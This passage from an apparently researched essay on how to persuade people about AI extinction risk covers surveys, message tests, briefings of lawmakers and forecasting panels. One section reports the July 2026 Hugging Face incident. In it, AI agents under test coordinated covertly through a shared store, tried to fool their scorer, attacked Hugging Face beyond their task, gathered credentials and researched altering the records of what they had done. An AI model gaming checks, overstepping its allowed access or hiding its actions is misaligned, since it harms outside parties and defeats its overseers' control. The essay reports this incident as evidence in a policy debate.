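| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(The remaining person had heard nothing at all.)

The people who lacked the most steps changed their views the most, as one would expect if the event supplied those steps. In the first round of the AI Impacts poll, by contrast, people who read counterarguments mostly lowered their estimates. The Harvard audience heard counterarguments too, but Soares was there to answer them.

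Other explanations fit just as well. People who know little about a subject usually hold their opinions less firmly, and might have moved as far in the other direction after an hour with a sceptic. Kestin and Soares had no control group, such as an audience for a talk on another book. They also waited until after the event to ask people how much they had known beforehand. Someone who was surprised by the arguments may have decided that they had known only "a little", and the same surprise may have raised their estimate.

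The experts' result is weaker than it looks, because only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts better appreciated some of the counterarguments, for instance that systems trained on human writing may understand human goals better. That is plausible, but two people could easily have lowered their answers by chance.

The bands exaggerate some changes. A person who went from 59% to 61% counts as having moved 20 points. The average is a better guide than the median, which can shift by a whole band when a few people cross one boundary. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if none of them changed their minds, the average rise would fall from 6.4 points to about 4.4.

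There was also some pressure to agree. The audience had just spent an hour with Soares, who believes that AI may kill everyone, before he and Kestin asked for their views. Anonymity reduced this pressure but did not remove it. Soares also co-wrote both the book and the study, and Kestin moderated the event it evaluated. They disclose all this and list most of these limits themselves, but a study by an independent team would have been more convincing.

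The survey can't show how the title affects people who dislike it, because everyone in the room had seen the title, or at least the subject, and chosen to spend an evening on it. Before Soares spoke, 57% of matched respondents put the risk at 40% or higher, and 93% agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, a far larger share than among Americans in general that year. Those who had heard only a little about the arguments started with estimates about as high as everyone else's. Someone who starts at 1% would have to move nearly twice as far to reach near-certainty as someone who starts at 50%, and may have chosen not to attend.

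Kestin and Soares found no significant relation between people's starting estimates and who changed their answer. That is mildly encouraging for the authors, but the study only included doubters who were willing to come and listen. To learn about the others, researchers would have to invite people to the same talk, randomly using either the book's title or a milder one, and count how many came and how many changed their minds. If the blunt title were slightly more persuasive to those who came but halved the audience, it would probably persuade fewer people overall. But frightening titles also attract people, so it might double the audience instead.

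## Campaigns of 2025 and 2026: opening with extinction or with nearer harms

Campaigners need to reach people who would never go to a talk like Soares's at Harvard, and they disagree about where to begin. Some begin with harms that most people already recognise, such as lost jobs or chatbots that hurt children, and then either lead up to catastrophe or leave it out. Others open conversations with the extinction claim and then explain it. Both groups have published encouraging results, but mostly from tests of their own methods.

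### Eighteen messages about AI

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Philip Trippenbach and three co-authors argue that campaigns should open with nearer harms. They accept that AI could cause human extinction, but think that talking about it hasn't built a public movement and won't. Two of the four work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk. The other two work at Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The paper names no outside funder.

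In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The test worked like this:

1. A respondent saw four of the messages, chosen at random.
2. The respondent picked the most and the least compelling of the four. The aim was to find out which messages would make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their local representative.
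3. The respondent did this 15 times, and so saw each message three or four times, against different rivals.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from giving everything a high rating. A message scores near zero if people pick it as best about as often as they pick it as worst.

Messages about jobs did best, and those about children came second. The three messages about children also had the most consistent scores, so their exact wording seems to have mattered little. Weapons of mass destruction had a modest appeal, and existential risk came last. The abstract overstates this result when it calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". It was worst or second worst for most groups, but fourth out of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

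A message can persuade people and still come last in a ranking. In this test, someone who would sign a petition about extinction, but would sign one about jobs first, counts against the extinction message. The test makes every respondent choose between priorities, and "other priorities" was already the most common reason people gave for disagreeing with the 2023 statement.

Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. The mental health theme did badly largely because of one sentence, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average rises to zero. A clumsy sentence about extinction could have lowered that theme's average just as much. Since the messages were too short to include an argument, the test can't show whether people would have found extinction more compelling after an explanation.

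The success of the jobs theme may be less useful than it looks, because people can agree about nearer harms without acting on them, just as they can with extinction. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position.

### Whether fear explains the low score

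Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why talk of extinction fails: people avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Underestimating exponential growth is close to inferential distance, because someone who doesn't grasp how quickly AI could improve is missing a step in the argument for acting soon. Avoiding reminders of death is a competing explanation, because a reader could follow every step and still turn away from a frightening conclusion.

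The idea comes from terror management theory, which holds that people who think about their own death defend themselves by clinging to their existing worldview and playing down the threat. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they have no direct evidence of this for AI, and their own results fit it poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring mass death to mind, yet they did better than messages about inequality. The paper also shows that Google searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, after news coverage of a 16-year-old's death, while searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low. This suggests that people take an intense interest in a death only if it has already happened.

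The best-known evidence that dire warnings can backfire is about climate change. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave people articles about global warming that ended with either terrible consequences or possible solutions. Participants who strongly believed that the world is just became more sceptical about global warming after reading the dire ending. Feinberg and Willer proposed that the ruin of innocent people contradicts the belief in a just world, and that doubting the warning protects that belief. This mechanism differs from both fear of death and inferential distance, since both articles contained the same scientific facts.

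The experiments were small, and the wider research on fear suggests the opposite. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined studies, many of them about health, with more than 27,000 participants in total. It found that frightening messages usually moved people in the intended direction, by about 0.29 standard deviations on average, and it found no circumstances in which they backfired. The messages worked better when they also told people what they could do about the danger.

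The little evidence about AI is consistent with this. In Johanna's experiment at Oxford, the frightening article led fewer people to rate the risk extremely low. It should have led more people to do so if fear caused denial in most readers. Fear could still stop people from opening an article, but an experiment that pays people to read can't detect that.

### The Hugging Face incident

The third reason, lack of personal experience, is more convincing. Trippenbach and colleagues mention *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that affected public opinion although no full nuclear war had ever happened. They think it worked because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many had lived through the Second World War. People had no such memories of AI, though an event in July 2026 gave them something closer to one.

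OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could break into software. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and, in this test, away from one another. To pass a task, an agent had to exploit a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The people who wrote the test hadn't realised that some of the tasks were impossible.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had already worked out the hidden data by a shortcut, but their reasoning showed they expected the automatic scorer to disqualify them for it, so they looked for ways to fool it. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that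 hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Some noted in their reasoning that this was outside their task but went ahead.

The agents gained nothing from the attack because, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the scorer never ran the check they were trying to get around. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot".

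METR tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Two of its staff and one person from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits and used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and limited what the investigators examined, excluding earlier incidents in training and a later break-in to its own systems. The investigators relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read much of the material. These are serious limits, but OpenAI is not the only source for the attack. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted its part.

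The incident supports some steps of the extinction argument better than others. It contradicts one person's 2023 claim that AI "will only do as programed", since nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. It also illustrates how training can produce the wrong aims. OpenAI found that during one training run its systems increasingly cheated by probing the system around them, and that training then reinforced this.

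The agents' behavior partly supports the next step, that a system with the wrong aims will seek power and resist correction. They collected passwords and access as a means to another goal, as the argument predicts, and they researched how to alter the records of what they had done. But that goal was a test score, and there is no sign that they had long-term plans or cared about survival.

The last step, permanent loss of control, gets almost no support, because people stopped the agents and repaired the systems. A sceptic may reasonably add that OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards, and that the agents broke into software because they had been set to do so.

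The incident doesn't settle the dispute between Carlsmith and Soares over whether people will learn from smaller failures. OpenAI did delay some training and tighten its controls. But in late May one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and the internet without permission, and the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant this was. One of the outside investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

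### The dial tests

The research firm Engagious was testing campaign messages when the details came out. It used dial tests, in which people turn a dial as they listen to show their response to each part of a message. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

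The message began with problems people already knew about, such as jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children. It then turned to catastrophe and finally to six policies:

- government tests of AI systems for risks
- a duty to report worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- stronger export controls on chips
- freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress doesn't
- more say for citizens over data centres

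In the first round, the argument for worrying about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, were worried. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The conservatives may simply not have trusted these men, in which case explaining more about AI might not have helped. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and warnings of catastrophe no longer seemed like fearmongering to them. Engagious describes the persuasive effect as "sizable".

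The report omits the number of participants, their scores, and the name of the client who paid for the work. The second script also differed in other ways. It acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. Any of these changes could have made the audience more receptive.

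Engagious also put familiar problems before catastrophe in every group, so its tests can't show that this order helped. The Hugging Face story might have worked just as well as an opening. Starting with familiar problems does make sense in light of the 2018 source experiments, because an audience should trust a speaker more on a surprising claim after hearing the speaker say things it expects, though the tuition experiment used the reverse order.

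The result still suggests that inferential distance may be easier to cross than a five-step argument implies. The participants presumably didn't learn how engineers train AI systems from a short script. They heard that something had happened, and an event needs less explanation than a prediction. The story may also leave people with the wrong explanation. Participants in the second round brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious thinks the films gave them a familiar reference point, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues worry that films make the danger seem fictional. The argument doesn't depend on AI hating people, and someone who accepts its conclusion because they picture a hateful AI may drop it on learning that the agents were trying to pass a test.

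Opinion polls don't yet show how much the incident changed public opinion. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, but many other events in that period may have contributed to the rise.

### Briefing lawmakers about extinction

ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, has taken the other approach with British politicians. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025), a ControlAI employee, gives her own account of meetings she held for the organisation between late 2024 and May 2025. Just over a third of the lawmakers sat in the House of Commons, and the rest sat in the House of Lords or the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

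About 80 to 85% of the lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of programs like ChatGPT. A staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Most offices had nobody with time to look into the subject.

García Martínez quotes Yudkowsky's 2007 essay on inferential distance and tries to follow it, though she brings up extinction early. She starts by telling a lawmaker that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and hands over the list of names. If she began with "AI poses an extinction risk", the lawmaker would ask "How so?", and she thinks she lacks the authority to answer convincingly on her own. Once the lawmaker wonders why these people are worried, she explains how developers train AI systems, using the phrase "AI is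 grown, not built".

If a lawmaker suspects the companies of hype, the advocate points to Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, and to employees who risked millions of dollars in shares by speaking out. In the trust model, these speakers would be unlikely to give the warning without good grounds. Engagious's first script relied on three company heads, which may partly explain why it did worse with conservatives.

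Conversation also brought out objections that a writer might not think to answer. One lawmaker assumed that a company's board would stop any dangerous project, because "that is what boards are for!" This belief had nothing to do with how AI works, but it conflicted with a premise of the argument, and García Martínez could only find it by asking. She would reply by asking whether boards always prevent harm.

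A third of the lawmakers she met publicly supported the campaign. She treats this as better evidence than their compliments, since politicians are usually polite to visitors. Most studies of persuasion don't measure real actions like this. But the lawmakers had agreed to a meeting, some because they were already interested in AI, and no comparison group got only a letter or a briefing about nearer harms.

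A lawmaker who thought extinction very unlikely could also support everything in the campaign's statement. It reports that experts *have stated* that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, says that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. Even so, staff and MPs who saw the draft wrongly predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

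García Martínez (2026) reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that more than 100 lawmakers supported the campaign by February 2026. She had given 140 introductory briefings by then, but this doesn't mean that 70% of them succeeded, because some supporters joined through colleagues who had already signed or after constituents wrote to them. She says the first few signatures were the hardest to get, partly because early supporters saw more risk in taking a stance, and that growth sped up after 40 or 50. This fits the suspicion, behind the 2023 statement, that people keep quiet about extinction for fear of looking foolish. It also makes later signatures weaker evidence about the argument, since some lawmakers may have trusted a colleague without examining it.

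Some supporters have gone further. In December 2025 MPs used debates and newspaper articles to call for a ban on superintelligence, and in January 2026 the House of Lords debated an international moratorium. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that 11 MPs from three parties sponsored an amendment that would give the government binding powers over catastrophic AI risk. The Commons hadn't considered it at the time of the report. Politicians have shown that they will discuss extinction in public, but not yet that they will legislate.

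One lawmaker interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The lawmaker understood the problem but expected to go home "very aware" with nothing to do. More argument would have been useless at that point, and García Martínez now mentions possible actions much earlier. Her change is consistent with the finding that frightening messages work better when they include a remedy.

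American politicians have also wanted something concrete. Before the Hugging Face incident, Representative Ted Lieu, who had once said AI "freaked" him out, explained in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* that being scared wasn't enough for legislation. He needed to know "what is the threat or the harm that we're trying to stop". The incident gave Senator Josh Hawley a specific attack to ask about. He sent OpenAI 16 questions about it, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026).

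The two strategies are closer than their supporters suggest. ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* advises the group's supporters to start with what AI can do today, move to near-term concerns that people already have, and only then introduce longer-term risks. Engagious's script follows nearly the same order. A lawmaker in a 45-minute meeting can ask what a startling claim means, but a friend may change the subject. The two sides disagree more sharply about whether a campaign needs to mention extinction at all.

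### Whether nearer harms win support for a different policy

In the first round of dial tests, people supported all six policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. A campaign for those policies therefore doesn't have to take people through the argument for existential risk first. Someone who thinks only an international halt will prevent extinction may find this worrying, because people can support a kill switch without asking whether an AI system might resist it.

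Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about present harms will lead to rules that also help prevent catastrophe. Public concern about suicides linked to chatbots, for example, might produce compulsory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protections. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into general environmental policy. They admit this might not happen, and that governments could stop at age limits or parental controls that calm the public and change little else.

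The messages that people find most compelling may not lead to the laws most relevant to AI safety. This danger seems greatest for jobs, the campaigns' most successful theme. A government can respond to job losses by paying for retraining or raising unemployment benefits, neither of which makes AI systems safer. Harm to children is more closely connected to testing and liability, although the easiest response is still an age limit.

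Soares similarly objected that measures against deepfakes wouldn't stop anyone from building a superintelligence. This objection is strongest if a ban is the only policy worth having. Campaigners who think that testing and incident reports would lower the risk substantially can achieve much of what they want with a campaign about nearer harms. So the choice of message depends partly on how dangerous the campaigner thinks AI is, and message tests can't show whether that view is right.

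A campaign that opens with extinction may still ask for less than it wants. ControlAI wants a ban, but its statement asked for regulation, and García Martínez doesn't say how many of the 100 supporters also favour a ban. She advises campaigners to be open about their larger aim and willing to compromise on details. She also warns them against changing their message to suit each audience, because lawmakers will notice and stop trusting them. A group that worries mainly about extinction but talks only about jobs risks losing that trust.

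### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

Critics of the extinction claim have the opposite worry. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 Nature editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the public can only worry about so much, each headline about extinction may leave less concern for biased algorithms and misinformation.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions, all about either AI's existential risk, its immediate harms, or its benefits, while a control group saw none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines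 in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines.

| What people rated | First test | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
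| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 (unclear) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 (unclear) | +0.07 (unclear) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 (unclear) | +0.11 (unclear) |

"Unclear" means that the result wasn't statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few would probably look significant by chance. The only sign of distraction in the table, the drop of 0.42, narrowly missed the corrected threshold and didn't reappear in the larger experiment in June. The headlines did make people think AI more capable of existential harm, which is further evidence against a general backfire.

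Neither researcher seems to have been promoting the extinction claim. Both are political scientists at the University of Zurich. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes the post in which Hoes announced the results and called the claim "sci-fi doom".

Whichever headlines they had seen, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. Yet they rated the impact of the two about equally, although anyone who took the question literally should have given extinction the highest possible rating. Perhaps people didn't picture what the words meant, or perhaps a scale from 1 to 10 leaves too little room to rate extinction above misinformation and job losses. Either way, a headline can raise concern without conveying how large the danger is supposed to be.

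The experiments measured what individuals thought just after reading a few headlines. Critics such as Kayser-Bril are at least as worried about governments, which have limited time to write laws and may use it on the wrong ones. A minister could remain fully concerned about biased algorithms and still use the only available slot in the legislative calendar for a bill on superintelligence. Hoes was careful to say only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

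In Westminster, attention may also have moved the other way, with a present harm giving some British lawmakers a reason to listen to a briefing about extinction. García Martínez says the spread of sexualised deepfakes led these lawmakers to doubt that existing laws were adequate and to seek a deeper understanding of AI.

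## The forecasting panels: sceptics who studied the arguments and still disagreed

If people reject the extinction claim because they are missing steps of the argument, sceptics who spend weeks studying the argument should become more inclined to accept the claim. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, has run two studies that test this. Many of the sceptics who took part had a record of predicting world events well.

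### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part, of whom 89 were experts on the risks in question and 80 were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants competed in teams for cash prizes, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. But no prize could reward a correct forecast of extinction by 2100, so the incentives could affect that forecast only indirectly.

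The experts were supposed to contribute knowledge and the superforecasters judgement until the two groups agreed, but they didn't agree about AI. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For any AI catastrophe, including those short of extinction, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the institute's report on its second study, gives these figures and reports that neither group persuaded the other much.

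Some readers of the results blamed something very like inferential distance. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants "hadn't really encountered arguments about AI extinction before", and that two months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, said he had spent so long on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten there were smart people who thought recent progress in AI was hype, and he wasn't prepared to explain why he disagreed. If they were right, more time and better-prepared advocates should have narrowed the disagreement.

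### Eight weeks of reading and argument

Rosenberg and colleagues designed their second study partly to find out. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to establish why. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, with 22 participants.

The researchers chose 11 people for the sceptical group, nine superforecasters and two experts, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. The concerned group consisted of 11 AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The researchers expected all of them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended or approved them.

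The sceptics first read Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century* and other material that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended. Most also attended three one-hour sessions where they could question specialists in AI risk. Both groups argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with somebody from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for events that might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

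Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that would keep the world economy or the human population at a tiny fraction of its present size for a million years.

| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
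| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so they didn't clearly move in either direction. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, not because of anything the sceptics had said.

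At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The two groups' summaries matched well. Both knew, for example, that sceptics think too many things would have to go wrong, and that concerned participants expect AI systems with very different aims to seek resources and try to preserve themselves. One sceptic conveyed the other side's irritation by writing that sceptics had offered "no convincing argument" against this point.

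This is fairly good evidence that the sceptics understood what they rejected. It would be stronger if independent judges had tried to tell the real arguments from the summaries. But some participants complained that the other side misunderstood them, and Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

The choice of participants is a more serious weakness. These sceptics had already spent months in a tournament about existential risk and ended with estimates below 1%, so they were probably harder to persuade than most people. Arguments that failed with them might still persuade other careful readers. But the tournament's superforecasters, whom the institute hadn't chosen for their views on AI, didn't change their minds much either. Even the sceptics of 2023 could have found that they had missed something and raised their estimates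 to 2 or 3%.

It is also not unusual for opponents to finish a collaboration like this unconvinced. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports what scholars said when asked whether such a project had changed their beliefs or their opponent's. About 34% described a change, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. Many of those disputes were about experiments that the two sides could run, but no such experiment could settle the dispute over existential risk from AI.

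### What the two groups still disagreed about

The sceptics generally expected AI to become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups also largely agreed that AI could turn out very badly within a thousand years. The next table shows the median chance they gave to at least one of these outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the human population, or a very large fall in human well-being.

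| When the bad outcome happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in this period | 70% | 60% |

(Medians for separate questions needn't add up to 100%.)

Several sceptics objected to being called unconcerned. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. Some of these sceptics, then, had not rejected the case for worrying about AI.

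Part of the remaining gap came from disagreement over how hard it would be to kill everybody, including people in remote places. But the gap was still wide when participants estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100, with group medians of 1% and 32%.

The groups also began from different comparisons, and no fact about how AI works settles which one to use. The sceptics noted that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years and that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would go on living safely beside something more intelligent than themselves.

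### How shared evidence can leave people far apart

Two people who start with different prior probabilities can accept the same evidence, reason correctly, and still reach very different conclusions. The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 25% probability is odds of 1 to 3, and 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999. New evidence multiplies the odds by how many times more likely that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

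Suppose a sceptic starts at 0.1% and a concerned person at 25%, the medians of the two groups in 2023. Both then learn something they consider ten times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. The sceptic's odds become 10 to 999, or about 1%, and the concerned person's become 10 to 3, or about 77%. The table shows the results for hypothetical evidence of different strengths.

| How likely the evidence is if the danger is real, compared with if it isn't | Sceptic ends at | Concerned person ends at |
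|---|---|---|
| One tenth as likely | 0.01% | 3% |
| 10 times as likely | 1% | 77% |
| 100 times as likely | 9% | 97% |
| 1,000 times as likely | 50% | 99.7% |

In the second row, the sceptic's belief rises tenfold, yet the gap between the two people grows from about 25 percentage points to 76. Each may well think the other has ignored the evidence, though neither is being stubborn. The reassuring evidence in the top row brings them within about 3 points of each other.

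Participants also looked for a question whose answer would bring their forecasts closer together by 2030. The best they found was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. The two would end up about 30 points apart if METR reached that conclusion and about 19 points apart if it didn't. On average, knowing the answer would narrow the gap by only about one point, mainly because the concerned participant would lower their forecast if METR didn't reach that conclusion.

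Someone might reply that the disagreement is evidence, so a sceptic who learns that an intelligent, informed person says 25% should perhaps raise their estimate, and the other person should lower theirs. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that fully rational people can't knowingly disagree if they start from identical priors and each knows the other's current estimate. But the assumption of identical priors is problematic, as *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out, and it plainly doesn't describe these two groups.

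### What each group counted as evidence

The groups also disagreed about how much weight to give arguments for events nobody has seen. Concerned participants gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, and the sceptics mostly didn't. One sceptic had spent enough time on thought experiments at college to distrust them. Another said that "reality usually overwhelms theory". In the calculation above, such a sceptic would multiply their odds by a number close to one after hearing even a very clever argument, because clever arguments for false predictions are common.

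The sceptics did name developments that would raise their estimates. If METR reached the conclusion described above, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. The sceptics gave METR a 1% chance of reaching it by 2030, while the concerned group gave it 25%. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the kind of real demonstration the sceptics had asked for, but only partly, because people stopped the agents. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether the sceptics respond to events as they said they would.

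The two groups also differed in whom they trusted. Participants considered how their estimates of the risk would change if at least three of five named alignment researchers (people who work on giving AI systems the aims their makers intend) halved their own by 2030. The median estimate among concerned participants would fall to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change their estimate at all. The sceptics would respond much more if superforecasters changed their minds.

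A single percentage may hide some of this. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance, not from randomness. Its example is a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. If asked how confident you are that a star will come up, you might reasonably answer one in six. If asked whether a star could come up, you might answer four in six. Two forecasters with the same information could therefore give very different numbers if one counts only dangers that somebody has demonstrated and the other counts every danger that nobody has ruled out.

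The forecasts were also less stable than their precision suggests. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37% if AI were to cause two deadly disasters by 2030, the second worse than the first. After about an hour on a version of the same question, the median was 17%. Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technology well over such long periods. Most research on forecasting skill covers political events within two years.

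### How quickly the world changes

When participants estimated the year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected even very capable AI to spread slowly. They pointed to self-driving cars, which can handle most situations but struggle with rare ones, and to how long robots take to catch up with software. They also thought people might decide not to use the most powerful systems widely.

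The difference was just as clear for economic growth. The concerned group's median chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070 was 43%, and the sceptics' was 2%. Every sceptic gave a lower figure than every concerned participant. If such growth happened, ten of the 22 participants would become more worried about extinction and four wouldn't change their estimate. The other eight would become less worried, partly because people would evidently have kept powerful AI under control.

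Some of the nearer forecasts can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions from 2022 that had answers by mid-2025. Across all of them, superforecasters and experts did about equally well. On AI, both groups expected progress to be slower than it was, and the superforecasters were further off, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

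The clearest example is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In 2022 the superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal in 2035, and the experts expected 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a success that early a 2.3% chance, and experts had given it 8.6%.

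This record weakens one of the sceptics' main reasons for calm. If AI's abilities arrive sooner than they expected, some of the risk they placed after 2100 may fall before then, and people will have less time to prepare. The record is also a reason to trust the superforecasters' timing less on AI, though a few AI questions are far from independent tests. A single underestimate of how fast language models would improve could make the forecasts on all of them wrong.

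An AI's success in mathematics doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction. A system can win a mathematics medal without having aims of its own, and many of the sceptics' reasons concerned aims and society's response, not ability. The participants themselves treated mathematical ability as weak evidence about the risk. In the 2023 study, the median sceptic would put the risk at 0.12% if AI solved new mathematical problems by 2030 and at 0.10% if it didn't, while the median concerned participant would put it slightly lower if AI solved them. The sceptics also thought this achievement more likely than the concerned group did, by 20% to 10%. The institute hopes that questions due by 2030 will show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views about existential risk.

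### Familiarity and concern among AI experts

Larger surveys can show whether experts who know more worry more, though they can't follow people through 80 hours of study. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025); "P(doom)" is slang for the chance of an AI catastrophe. Of those surveyed, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the idea behind step 4 of the extinction argument. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas, and Field concludes that communication about AI safety should begin with basic concepts.

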